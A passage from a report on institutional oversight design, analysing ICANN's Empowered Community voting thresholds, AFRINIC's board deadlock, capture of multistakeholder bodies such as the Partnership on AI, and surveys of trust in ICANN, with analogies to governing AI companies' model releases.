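If the powers are too hard to use, the board should have gone ahead in many of these cases, and its opponents should have failed to stop it. The opponents' own records would also need to show that the procedure was the obstacle. Good evidence would be a council that wanted to petition but couldn't meet in time, or one that had a majority in favor but not in both of its houses. The closest example is the trademark owners in 2025, who wanted to join ALAC and could not do so on their own. But they were one of several groups in the GNSO, and most of the others disagreed with them.

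## Voting thresholds, deadlines and paralysis

Outside groups may use their power over a board out of hostility or by mistake, so organizations usually require several groups to agree before acting, which also makes justified action harder. ICANN's Empowered Community needs support from three of its five members to reject a change to a standard bylaw and from four to reject a budget. In its first ten years, it rejected no standard bylaw changes or budgets.

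### The two costs of a voting rule

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that the best voting threshold minimizes the combined burden of being outvoted and of reaching agreement. The harm people suffer when others decide against them falls as the required share of votes rises, and disappears under unanimity because anyone can refuse. The burden of reaching agreement rises with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity, when the last few holdouts can demand concessions for their votes. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about 50%, and thought that decisions capable of doing more harm deserved higher thresholds.

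Their argument fits ICANN's approval actions well, because disagreement leaves the old rule in place. With rejection actions, disagreement lets the board's decision stand, so a higher threshold mostly protects the board from the participants and does little to protect participants from decisions they oppose.

In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for change. George Tsebelis, who developed the idea, argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart. In most cases, ICANN's thresholds prevent any one participant from becoming a veto player. Murphy (2017), in *Time to show ICANN who's boss!*, explained that requiring three votes in favor and no more than one against was meant to ensure fairly broad consensus without letting one community stonewall the others.

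### A model with five bodies

Suppose a board has made a bad decision and five outside bodies are considering whether to reject it. Each body independently supports the rejection with probability p = 0.7, objects with probability q = 0.2 and abstains with probability 0.1. The chance that at least three support it is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five bodies support the rejection. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three bodies out of five.

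If the rules also allow no more than one objection, we subtract the probability that three bodies support the rejection and the other two object, which is 10p³q², or 0.137. That leaves 0.70. If the rules require four supporters, only the last two terms of the formula count, and the chance is 0.53.

Now suppose the board's decision was sound, and each body supports rejecting it with probability 0.2 and objects to rejecting it with probability 0.7. The same formulas give the third column below.

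| Rule | Justified action passes | Unjustified action passes | Justified action passes if one body always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporters | 0.84 | 0.058 | 0.65 |
| Three supporters, at most one objection | 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.65 |
| Four supporters | 0.53 | 0.007 | 0.24 |

Requiring four supporters prevents nearly every mistaken action but also blocks almost half of the justified ones. Compared with a rule that requires three supporters and allows one objection, it prevents 12 more mistakes per thousand unjustified attempts and blocks about 172 more actions per thousand justified attempts. If justified and unjustified attempts were equally common, the stricter rule would be worthwhile only if a mistaken rejection did at least 14 times as much harm as failing to make a justified one. That seems unlikely for ICANN's budget, since a caretaker budget would keep the organization running.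 The stricter rule would make more sense if most attempts were unjustified.

The last column matters for ICANN because governments and the number registries may often be silent. If one body always abstains, a four-supporter rule requires all four others to agree, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.24. If two always abstain, the action cannot pass. A rule requiring three supporters and at most one objection works much better when a body is silent, partly because that body never objects.

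In the model, the GAC carve-out has the odd effect of making a budget easier to reject. With governments excluded, rejection takes three of the other four participants and has a 0.65 chance of success, compared with 0.53 when all five vote under the normal rule. The Community could therefore find it easier to reject a budget containing something governments had asked for than one containing an equally bad idea from the board.

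These probabilities are only illustrative, and ICANN's two petitions clearly did not have a 70% chance of support from each body. If they had, the chance that all four other participants would support neither petition would have been 0.3⁸, or less than one in ten thousand. Neither petition gained a second supporter, so a lower final threshold would not have changed either outcome.

### When bodies do not vote independently

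Real bodies influence one another, read the same news, rely on some of the same experts and, at ICANN, may share some participants. In the extreme case where all five always vote the same way, a justified action passes with probability 0.7 and an unjustified one with probability 0.2, whatever the threshold.

In a milder case, the five bodies vote as a bloc half the time and independently otherwise. Under a four-supporter rule, the chance that a justified action passes rises from 0.53 to 0.61, while the chance that an unjustified one passes rises from 0.007 to about 0.10, a much larger proportional increase. A high threshold prevents mistakes mainly because several bodies would have to make the same mistake separately, so it protects much less when they all rely on the same bad information.

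If two of the five bodies always take opposite sides, one supporting and the other objecting, a proposal that needs four supporters must win all of the other three, which has a probability of 0.34. At ICANN, however, domain sellers and trademark owners both belong to the GNSO, so their conflicts are more likely to keep the GNSO from supporting anything than to produce two opposing votes in the Community.

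### Two bodies are enough to protect a board

Under a four-supporter rule, a board is safe if two of the five bodies side with it or miss the deadline, so it may not have to persuade anyone. If only three supporters are needed, two silent bodies are not enough to protect the board. It needs two bodies to object or three to withhold their support.

High thresholds therefore guard against capture of the Community's powers but make a captured board harder to correct. A company that wanted to use the Community to cancel ICANN's budget would need influence in four separate bodies. But if it already had a compliant board, influence in two would be enough to protect its gains. Those two bodies could also block a recall of the whole board, which requires four supporters.

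An organization could reduce this problem by lowering the threshold when bodies abstain, much as ICANN does when it excludes governments. If one body abstained, three supporters would then be enough. But a small, active minority could take control whenever the others lost interest, so the rule would still need a minimum number of supporters.

### Requiring a majority in every group

Some organizations require a majority within each group, which makes every group a veto player.

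The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in all three chambers, so timber companies cannot outvote environmental groups by signing up more companies. If each chamber cast 100 votes, a motion with 98 votes in two chambers and 49 in the third would fail despite 82% support overall.

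The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for health programs in poorer countries, has a board of twenty voting members in two blocs of ten. One bloc represents donor governments, private companies and foundations. The other represents governments of countries where the programs operate, nongovernmental organizations and people affected by the diseases. The board tries to reach consensus, but if it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of each bloc. When everyone votes, the threshold is seven of the ten members in each bloc, so four members of one bloc can stop a decision the other sixteen support.

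These rules suit organizations that would fail if any one group left. The Global Fund would have no money without its donors, and a forest label that environmental groups had abandoned would be worth little to timber companies. The rules work less well when one group benefits from the status quo, because that group can block every proposal. Each added group also makes a justified proposal less likely to pass. If each group independently backs such a proposal with probability 0.7, it passes with probability 0.49 with two groups and 0.34 with three.

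A group may also need more than one internal majority before its support counts toward the overall threshold. To support a petition, the GNSO needs a majority in each of its council's two houses. If each house independently had a 70% chance of agreeing, the GNSO would have a 49% chance of doing so, and the chance of rejecting a bad budget would fall from 53% to 44%. Some proposals for AI companies would similarly require majorities of both workers and shareholders.

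### How AFRINIC lost its board

An organization can also become paralyzed because too few directors remain to hold a meeting. This happened at AFRINIC, the Mauritius-based internet number registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, which is one of the five registries that make up ICANN's Address Supporting Organization.

The dispute concerned more than six million internet addresses that AFRINIC had allocated from 2013 onwards to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng. In 2021 AFRINIC moved to take them back. On 29 March that year a judge barred it from ending Cloud Innovation's membership while the case continued, according to the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *Cloud Innovation Ltd v African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) Ltd* (2021). More lawsuits followed. They froze AFRINIC's bank account and prevented it from making policy or holding elections, according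 to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025), a commentary by an academic research group.

AFRINIC has lacked a fully independent, working board since 2022. In *Benjamin Adzenyamebeye Eshun v African Network Information Centre AfriNIC Ltd*, a lawyer argued before the Supreme Court of Mauritius that only three of the nine directors required by AFRINIC's constitution remained. A meeting needed five directors, so the applicant asked the court to appoint five more and to treat them as elected.

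In September 2023 a commercial court appointed an official receiver to manage AFRINIC on the court's behalf. AFRINIC appealed through a former director. In the Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024), Cloud Innovation objected that AFRINIC's attorney had no standing to bring the appeal. Wilberforce Chambers' *Receiver restored* (2024), a note from the chambers of Cloud Innovation's barrister, reports that he also argued that AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed director. AFRINIC's lack of a board had become a reason to question its ability to defend itself in court. On 15 October 2024 the judges restored the receiver and allowed two months to complete an election, according to AFRINIC's *Court Update*.

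The election took place eight months later, in June 2025, under a new receiver, Gowtamsingh Dabee. ICANN publicly questioned whether the process was fair and asked the court to replace the nominating committee. An association of Tanzanian internet providers had already won a temporary order delaying the vote. On 19 June the court dismissed both challenges. The judge found that ICANN had no standing and criticized it for working against the goal of giving AFRINIC a board.

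ISPA (2025), a South African association of internet providers, wrote that the chair of the nominations committee suspended the election on Monday 23 June after reports of irregularities, and that several parties complained to the police about voting fraud. It said the receiver announced on Wednesday that counting had continued, but annulled the election that evening after objections from ICANN, the Mauritian government and others. Dabee (2025), in *Communique Annulation of the 2025 Board Election Process*, said the annulment was necessary to protect AFRINIC's legitimacy. ICANN's president, Lindqvist (2025), complained in July that AFRINIC was preparing another election without explaining what had gone wrong in the last one.

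The court extended the deadline to 30 September. Meanwhile, Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind AFRINIC up. The newspaper L'Express reported that the government of Mauritius had made AFRINIC a "declared company", a special status under company law. Members voted again in September and elected eight directors. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, noted that AFRINIC could now convene a board for the first time since 2022.

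This restored only part of AFRINIC's independence. AFRINIC told members that the board had acted "with the consent of the Receiver" when it filled a seat on the Address Supporting Organization's council. The board also set up committees to review work paused since 2022. By November 2026 AFRINIC was holding a policy meeting in Cape Town to discuss six draft proposals, according to APO Group's *The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC)* (2026).

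The receiver was still in office that month. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reported that the receiver was trying to have Cloud Innovation removed from the official register of AFRINIC's company members. Cloud Innovation replied that a June 2025 court order required AFRINIC to list it.

The court also has not yet decided whether to wind AFRINIC up. In May 2026 it allowed ICANN to join the case (AFRINIC, 2026). CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* cites an unnamed judge who expected the case to return to court in February 2027, though no published order sets that date.

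Empty board seats and litigation caused this deadlock, not high voting thresholds. AFRINIC's quorum was a reasonable safeguard against a few directors acting alone, but once enough seats were empty, nobody could act. Every remedy then needed a court, and almost every step gave someone another decision to challenge. In practice, an injunction can let one party veto a decision without anyone else's support. Few organizations face an opponent with as much at stake as Cloud Innovation, so AFRINIC is an extreme case. But anyone who gives outsiders the right to sue should expect some of them to use it to cause delay.

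### Seventy days and seven weeks

A full rejection by ICANN's Empowered Community takes at least 70 days, in four stages of 21, 7, 21 and 21 days. Under ICANN's bylaws, each stage starts when the previous one expires, and the Community's administration certifies the result only after the last one ends, so the process would take just as long if all five participants opposed the board's decision on the first day.

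Other powers are no faster. Recalling the whole board can also take 70 days. The participants can take 72 days to approve a community request for reconsideration, and the board then normally has up to 135 days to answer and may refuse. The request can therefore take 207 days, or nearly seven months.

AI companies work much faster. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google had released four models in seven weeks. At that rate, Google would release five or six models in the time it takes to complete one ICANN rejection process.

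The comparison is a little unfair to ICANN. Its bylaws seldom need to change quickly, and an amendment does not take effect while the participants are considering whether to reject it, so the delay does not harm the objectors. A similar procedure for AI models would either delay each release by more than two months or let it go ahead during the dispute. If the release went ahead, the company might already have replaced the model by the time the outside groups rejected it. The company could withdraw a model that it ran on its own computers, but it could not recover copies of a model that it had published for anyone to download.

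Shorter deadlines would help only if the outside bodies could meet them, and ICANN's participants already struggled with the one-week deadline in June 2026. If tighter deadlines in the five-body model cut each body's chance of supporting a justified action from 0.7 to 0.5, because more of them ran out of time and abstained, the chance of success under a four-supporter rule would fall from 0.53 to 0.19. Under a rule requiring three supporters and at most one objection, it would fall from 0.70 to 0.45.

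Slow bodies are better suited to decisions that last. For example, an outside group could spend 70 days deciding what tests a company must run before any release, and leave full-time staff or inspectors to check each model against those rules. The group would have less control over individual releases, but it could finish the rules before they were needed.

### Default rules and emergency powers

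Default rules determine what happens while the groups are deciding or if they never agree. One example is ICANN's caretaker budget, which must continue to pay for the ombudsman, mediation and independent review. Without that requirement, a budget dispute might cut off the funds for resolving it.

Choosing a default means deciding which delay is less harmful. If OpenAI's releases needed its safety committee's consent, instead of going ahead unless the committee stepped in, a divided or absent committee would stop them all. That would be safer if the main danger were a bad release, but it would also give the company a strong reason to fill the committee with people who approve releases quickly.

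Simple rules about absences and vacancies can prevent some deadlocks. Reynoso told ICANN's Seville forum that the four-member ICANN committee, which needs full attendance, meets monthly. If each member independently attended 90% of meetings, the committee would have a quorum 66% of the time and lose about four meetings a year. With an equally reliable alternate for each member, it would have a quorum 96% of the time and lose about one meeting every two years.

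AFRINIC might have escaped its deadlock if directors had stayed in office until members elected their successors, or if the remaining three could have filled vacancies temporarily. Either rule would have needed a firm time limit, because it would have given the directors a reason to delay elections. AFRINIC is now considering a new constitution, which CircleID's *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test* describes as a possible way out of the litigation and disputed elections, provided that it restrains the registry's leaders and administrators as well as outsiders who want to capture the registry.

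An organization can give a small group emergency power over decisions that cannot wait. For example, three people on call might be able to suspend a release for 14 days while the full set of outside bodies decided whether to extend the suspension. The suspension would lapse if they did not agree to extend it in time. This would combine a fast decision with broad consent, but the bodies would have far less time than ICANN's participants get, so they would need staff and the ability to meet at short notice.

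Emergency measures also tend to outlast the emergency. ICANN's twelve-month delay to its accountability review became open-ended. AFRINIC's receiver, whose main task was to organize an election, was still in office more than a year after members elected a board. A fixed expiry date that only the outside bodies can extend would prevent this, but if they still could not agree by that date, the organization would be deadlocked again.

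## How bodies meant to represent outsiders are captured

A group with narrow interests can follow every rule and still gain control of a body meant to represent outsiders. It can pay the body's costs, send staff to every meeting, or sign up new members just before a vote. It may not need control if the body has no power over anything the group cares about.

### When industry pays the budget

An organization that depends on one industry for its income has a reason to avoid annoying that industry, even if nobody threatens it, because its managers know that the industry funds their salaries.

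ICANN gets nearly all its money from companies it oversees. Registries run top-level domains such as .com, registrars sell names in those domains, and both pay ICANN fees under contract. In the year to June 2026, registries paid $97.8 million and registrars $67.3 million, about 95% of ICANN's revenue of $174.4 million, according to *ICANN nimmt mehr ein* in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief. One registry and one registrar, which ICANN did not name, together paid 38% of revenue. They are probably Verisign, which runs .com, and GoDaddy, the largest registrar. Domain Incite's *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half* named both as the biggest payers in an earlier year, when Verisign provided over a third of revenue.

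At ICANN, paying more does not bring more seats. Country-code operators gave $2.3 million in voluntary contributions, just over 1% of ICANN's revenue, yet they nominate as many directors as the GNSO, to which the registries and registrars belong. Registries and registrars together make up one of the two houses of the GNSO's council and can stop it from supporting a petition, but this formal advantage does not depend on how much they pay.

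The fees also affect ICANN's incentives. In the nine months to March 2026, ICANN received 69% of its operating funding from transaction fees, which rise with the number of domain registrations (ICANN, 2026). It therefore gains when the industry sells more names, whether or not users need them. Applications for new top-level domains bring in far larger sums. Domain Brief's *Die Bewerbungsgebühren lassen ICANNs Mittel auf 890 Millionen Dollar steigen* reported that these applications were the main reason ICANN's funds grew by $348 million in the three months to September 2026. ICANN still records most of that money as a liability because it hasn't yet done the work the fees pay for.

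The best-documented complaint that ICANN favored its funders concerns domain prices. In 2019 ICANN renewed the contracts for .org and .info and removed the limits on what the two registries could charge, despite thousands of public comments against the change. Namecheap, a registrar, took the decision to independent review. According to Domain Incite, the panel essentially ruled that ICANN had breached its bylaws by being as secretive as it could. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN on Namecheap decision* (2023) reports that ICANN acknowledged another finding, that the board should have made the decision itself. The panel did not annul the contracts but recommended that ICANN review the decision and possibly negotiate to restore the limits.

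A board committee then discussed the ruling at eight meetings and had an economist study the two domains' market power, according to ICANN (2024). In September 2024 Namecheap filed a second challenge, accusing ICANN of failing to remedy its breaches (Namecheap, 2024). Two months later the committee recommended leaving the contracts without price limits.

The outcome favored the registries, but that doesn't prove that the fees they pay ICANN influenced the decision. ICANN charges a fixed amount per registration, so higher prices would not raise its income. Registrars also fund ICANN, and Namecheap, a registrar, had a commercial reason to want the price limits because registrars buy from registries. The secrecy was still harmful because it kept outsiders from finding out who had influenced the decision.

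ICANN's dealings with Verisign look worse. In 2020 ICANN agreed to let Verisign raise the price of .com names by up to 7% in four of every six years, and Verisign promised ICANN $20 million over five years for security work. The US Commerce Department had accepted the price increases in 2018, so Verisign had less need to buy ICANN's agreement. Even so, it is hard for ICANN to show that the payment and its decision were unrelated.

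Some evidence also suggests that ICANN can act against its funders. According to its *FY26 Budget* (2025), ICANN raised the fees it charges registries and registrars starting in January 2025. It also blocked the sale of the .org registry, which pays it fees. Neither example is conclusive, because ICANN needed the extra money and California's attorney general was pressing it to stop the sale. ICANN seems attentive to the domain industry but not controlled by any one company.

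The largest payer's share of a body's income is a better warning sign of capture than the whole industry's share, because competing companies rarely act together. The risk is greater if that payer can stop paying. Verisign could not withhold its fees without risking its right to run .com, whereas a company that makes voluntary donations can give less the next year.

### When only people with paid time can attend

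Companies can pay employees to read long documents and fly to meetings, while volunteers have to read them in the evenings and use their holidays to travel. Over several years, the companies' representatives learn the procedures and get to know one another, and many volunteers give up.

Six organized groups, including the registries and the registrars, and a couple of individuals commented on ICANN's draft plans and budgets for the 2027 financial year, according to ICANN (2026). ICANN's staff submitted the comment for ALAC, the users' committee. Such help makes it easier for volunteers to take part, but it leaves the committee relying on the organization it is supposed to hold to account.

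ICANN also pays for some volunteers to travel. It paid for hotels for 441 staff and funded travelers at its March 2026 meeting in Mumbai. This support has limits. In September 2026, Domain Brief reported that representatives of African users had asked for money and that the board had responded with a stocktaking.

Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, made a similar complaint about the European Union's AI Act, arguing that the consultations were largely inaccessible to ordinary citizens and nonprofits, while industry associations such as DigitalEurope noticeably influenced the wording. This was an opinion piece and did not measure anyone's influence. Sorting attendance lists by employer is a simple way to look for the problem elsewhere. If the same few companies appear every year while the volunteers keep changing, the companies probably have more influence than their number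 of seats suggests.

### When one side recruits the voters

If anyone can join an organization and vote, a company can pay people to do so. The US Supreme Court described an unusually blatant case in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the 1980 annual meeting. The recruits included sales agents and a sales director's wife. The companies paid more than $100,000 for memberships and attendance, and organizers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote.

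The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them. The Japanese campaign in ICANN's 2000 election had broken no rules either. A plastic tubing manufacturer sued the largest steel tubing maker under competition law and won.

Proxy voting makes it easier to capture an election by recruiting members, because one person can cast the votes of many members who never attend. Fraud is a separate danger, and complaints about it preceded the annulment of AFRINIC's election in June 2025. Recruitment drives are fairly easy to spot if the organization publishes its membership figures. A sudden rise in membership before a disputed vote is suspicious, particularly if many new members share an employer or someone else paid their fees.

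### When larger members have more votes

Companies that contribute more money often ask for more votes, and may refuse to join without them. But a few large members can then outvote everyone else. Suppose an association has 990 small members with one vote each and ten large ones with 200 votes each. The ten large members have 2,000 of the 2,990 votes, or 67%.

ICANN's contracts with registrars give large payers this kind of weight. Registrars must approve the variable fees ICANN charges them, and those approving must together pay two-thirds of all registrar fees. Large registrars that together pay just over a third can therefore block approval. ICANN has some protection because its other contracts let it collect the money through registries instead.

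A large member with such a veto can delay reform for years, as the United States did at the International Monetary Fund. In 2010 the Fund's members agreed to give developing countries a larger share of the votes. The change needed 85% of the existing vots, and the United States had about 17%. It took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. Nominet limits how many votes its largest members can have. Outsiders can judge whether a limit is low enough by counting how few members it would take to win or block a vote.

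### When governments fill seats meant for others

Governments can influence a body through organizations that claim to be independent of them, as well as through their official seats. The United Nations accredits nongovernmental organizations to attend and speak at some of its meetings. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 accredited organizations from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and found that more than half had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

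ICANN bars national officials from its board. That rule would not exclude someone who holds no office but depends on a ministry for funding or future work. A government may not need to hide its influence if the law lets it choose the public's representatives, for example by letting a president appoint and dismiss an AI company's public directors. Checks of a representative's independence should cover who pays them and whether they have ever publicly disagreed with their own government.

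### MSI Integrity's study of 40 initiatives

Civil society groups can also win seats but change very little. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, spent ten years studying this problem. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 international multistakeholder initiatives, including the Forest Stewardship Council and Fairtrade International. Each has a governing body with several kinds of members, standards that affect human rights, and some way of checking whether companies or governments comply.

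The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analyzed more than 1,500 pages of procedures. They did not examine all 40 initiatives on every question.

| Subject | Initiatives examined | What MSI Integrity found |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Those that disclose who sits on their main governing body | 98% included both industry and civil society, but only 13% included the people affected |
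| Monitoring | The 10 oldest and 10 newest | None had rules to deal with the full range of obstacles to reporting abuse, such as fear of reprisals |
| Discipline | 18 that can discipline members | 11 listed the members they had suspended or expelled |
| Remedy | 27 with a complaints procedure | 7 disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints |
| Impact | The 20 oldest | 5 had directly measured their effect on the people affected in the previous five years |

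None of the 40 initiatives gave affected people a majority on its board. Most relied on civil society organizations to speak for workers and local communities, but these organizations often lacked the money and technical staff to keep up with companies. They also usually needed companies' votes to pass a reform, so companies could refuse or delay until the civil society organizations ran out of resources. Most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections, and if an initiative did find serious abuse, the company could leave.

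MSI Integrity concluded that multistakeholder initiatives had failed to protect human rights, although they were useful for learning and building trust. It wanted governments to regulate companies as well, and thought workers and communities should own and run more businesses.

The evidence is strong on representation and procedures but weaker on results. An initiative can have poor written rules and still persuade a company to treat workers better. MSI Integrity did not make comparisons with similar industries that lacked an initiative, and it described outside research on farming and forestry schemes as mixed and inconclusive. It also cautioned that its conclusions might not apply equally to every initiative. Of the 40 initiatives, only the Global Network Initiative worked specifically on technology. The proposal to change who owns companies goes well beyond what the study tested.

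MSI Integrity asked for criticism and, with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, launched a series of responses (Evans and Ostrow, 2020, *Rethinking MSIs*). One contribution on the clinic's site, subtitled "Time to bury MSIs? Not so fast", pointed out that the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter movement had exposed severe weaknesses in governments too. This matters because MSI Integrity was relying on governments to do what the initiatives had not.

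Later research also casts doubt on inspections. In *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021), Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University reported that nearly half of about 40,000 factory audits relied on false or unreliable information. Not all of these audits were for multistakeholder initiatives, but many such initiatives use the same method.

### The Partnership on AI

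The Partnership on AI, the best-known AI body of this kind, has even less authority over its members. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. It brings companies together with nonprofits, universities and media organizations to write guidance, which members may ignore.

Partnership on AI's rules contain several protections against corporate control. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, companies and nonprofits must have equal numbers of directors, and the board does not decide the results of individual projects. Companies cannot attach conditions to their main donations, and nonprofit members pay no fees. In 2026 an executive from the BBC replaced one from Apple as chair, Partnership on AI announced. But companies provided 53% of its revenue in 2025, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), and foundations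 and other philanthropic donors provided the rest.

Access Now, an international digital rights organization, joined the Partnership on AI in 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for harm, and warned that ethical principles would not be enough without binding rules. It resigned in October 2020.

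Access Now wrote in its resignation letter to the Partnership on AI that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the organization. Access Now had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

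Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes time and that its programs had been running for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) reported that Lyons pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also described work on fairness and transparency that had influenced companies, but declined to name them. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

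The Partnership had shown it could take a firm position on a controversial technology by opposing the use of algorithms to decide whether defendants should stay in jail before trial. Facial recognition was different because two members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among its best-known sellers, while other members were campaigning to ban it. This difference suggests that members' commercial interests mattered, though two examples cannot prove it. Both companies temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during mass protests against racism. Public pressure seems to have achieved more in a few weeks than discussion inside the Partnership had.

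Access Now may not have been the only group to leave. The Partnership's 2025 member list includes the American Civil Liberties Union but not Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or Human Rights Watch, all of which VentureBeat had named as members in 2020. The list does not explain why they are absent.

A later study, *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), offers a more favorable view from people who took part. It draws on interviews with 23 people about the deepfake contest and the Partnership's voluntary guidance on synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. Thirteen came from organizations that had participated, including seven companies and three civil society groups. The other ten were policymakers from Europe and North America.

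One civil society participant described the Partnership as "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought it had just enough distance from the company to be useful. Several interviewees valued voluntary guidance as preparation for laws, but an industry participant said that voluntary commitments did not motivate companies to act and had no "teeth". A civil society participant noticed a change in companies' willingness to help write shared rules, which Leibowicz linked partly to the threat of regulation and to political pressure.

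Leibowicz discloses that she works for the Partnership and led both projects. Most people who agree to join such projects already see some value in them, and several participants declined interviews because of employer restrictions. The study shows what participants thought they had gained, but it did not test whether companies behaved differently.

The Partnership's equal board may prevent companies from dictating its guidance, but it gives nonprofits no power over the companies' products. Companies gain credibility from working with well-known critics, while the critics mainly get information and contacts. A nonprofit deciding whether to stay could ask for one example of a decision that a company reversed because civil society objected. If nobody can give one after several years, the nonprofit's membership is probably helping the companies more than the public.

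### Safeguards

Each of the usual safeguards addresses some routes to capture and leaves others open.

| Safeguard | Route it makes harder | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funding | Industry pays the budget | In partial use at ICANN and the Partnership on AI, with no clear measure of its effect |
| Paid participation | Only people with paid time can attend | ICANN pays for travel, but its effect on decisions is unclear |
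| Term limits | The same insiders stay in control | Common on boards, but hard to separate from other rules |
| Conflict disclosure | Representatives hide who pays them | Laboratory experiments, with discouraging results |
| Membership cut-off dates | One side recruits voters | In use at the fire association |
| Random selection | One side recruits voters or governments place their people | Many citizens' assemblies have used it |

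A compulsory levy makes an organization more independent than donations do, provided the companies paying it cannot set the rate. Money from foundations reduces dependence on industry, but foundations have their own priorities and can also stop giving.

Paying volunteers for their time would let more people take part than paying only for their flights. The money should come from a fund that the organization they oversee cannot cut, or representatives may hesitate to criticize that organization.

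Term limits, such as ICANN's limit of three consecutive terms for directors, help less than they appear to. A large company that loses its representative can send another employee with the same instructions, while a small nonprofit may lose the only person who understands the subject. Term limits work better on committees that choose board members, where long-serving insiders could otherwise keep picking their friends.

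Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. Committees may behave differently, since members can question one another over months. But barring members from voting on matters in which they have a financial interest seems safer than relying on disclosure alone.

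The fire association now lets people vote at its technical meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days. That rule would have stopped a late recruitment drive like the steel companies' campaign, but not a company that planned further ahead. ICANN's 2000 election had a cut-off more than two months before the vote, but the Japanese and Chinese campaigns had done their recruiting by then. A cut-off works best if it falls before anyone knows what the vote will be about.

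Random selection makes it much harder to recruit members in advance. To expect a tenth of the seats in an assembly drawn from a million people, a company would need to influence about 100,000 of them before the draw. It would do better to wait and then try to influence the members chosen, or the officials who choose their expert witnesses and write the questions. An assembly therefore needs rules on contact with lobbyists and a say in which experts it hears.

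## Whether outside representation raises legitimacy and changes decisions

Giving seats and vetoes to groups that represent outsiders may achieve little, even when nobody captures those groups. A formal role for outsiders might make people trust an organization more without changing its decisions, or it might change decisions without the public noticing. Researchers have mostly studied trust at ICANN and decisions at European companies with worker directors.

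### How much people trust ICANN

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) reports interviews with 529 people in 2018 and 2019. The 467 insiders included all 30 people who had served on ICANN's board since 2015, along with 132 staff and 305 regular participants in its community. The other 62 people worked on internet governance but took no part in ICANN. The interviewers asked each person how much confidence they had in ICANN's current workings, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

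| Group | People interviewed | Average confidence (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 132 | 3.11 |
| Board members | 30 | 3.00 |
| Community participants | 305 | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 2.18 |

Confidence was highest among the people who run ICANN and lowest among those who only observe it. Within the community, groups with more formal power did not seem to have more confidence. Government participants averaged 2.58, although governments nominate no directors. Companies in the domain industry averaged 2.45 and civil society 2.39, but these differences were not statistically significant.

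Insiders had more confidence in the Internet Engineering Task Force (3.14) than in ICANN (2.54). The task force has no formal members and makes technical decisions by rough consensus instead of voting. A technical body can evidently earn the trust of people who know it well without giving any constituency a veto.

A separate survey covered 860 political and social leaders outside internet policy, in six countries and in international organizations. Half of them gave no opinion on ICANN. The rest rated it 1.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, which put it fifth among fourteen global institutions, just behind the United Nations and just ahead of the World Bank. Averages ranged from 1.27 in the Philippines to 1.93 in the United States.

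Neither survey asked the general public, because the researchers judged that too few people had heard of ICANN, so the evidence leaves out the billions of users whom ALAC claims to represent. The interviews began two years after the Empowered Community received its powers, and the researchers had no equivalent survey from before 2016. They could therefore measure how much people trusted ICANN with those powers in place, but not whether the powers had changed that trust.

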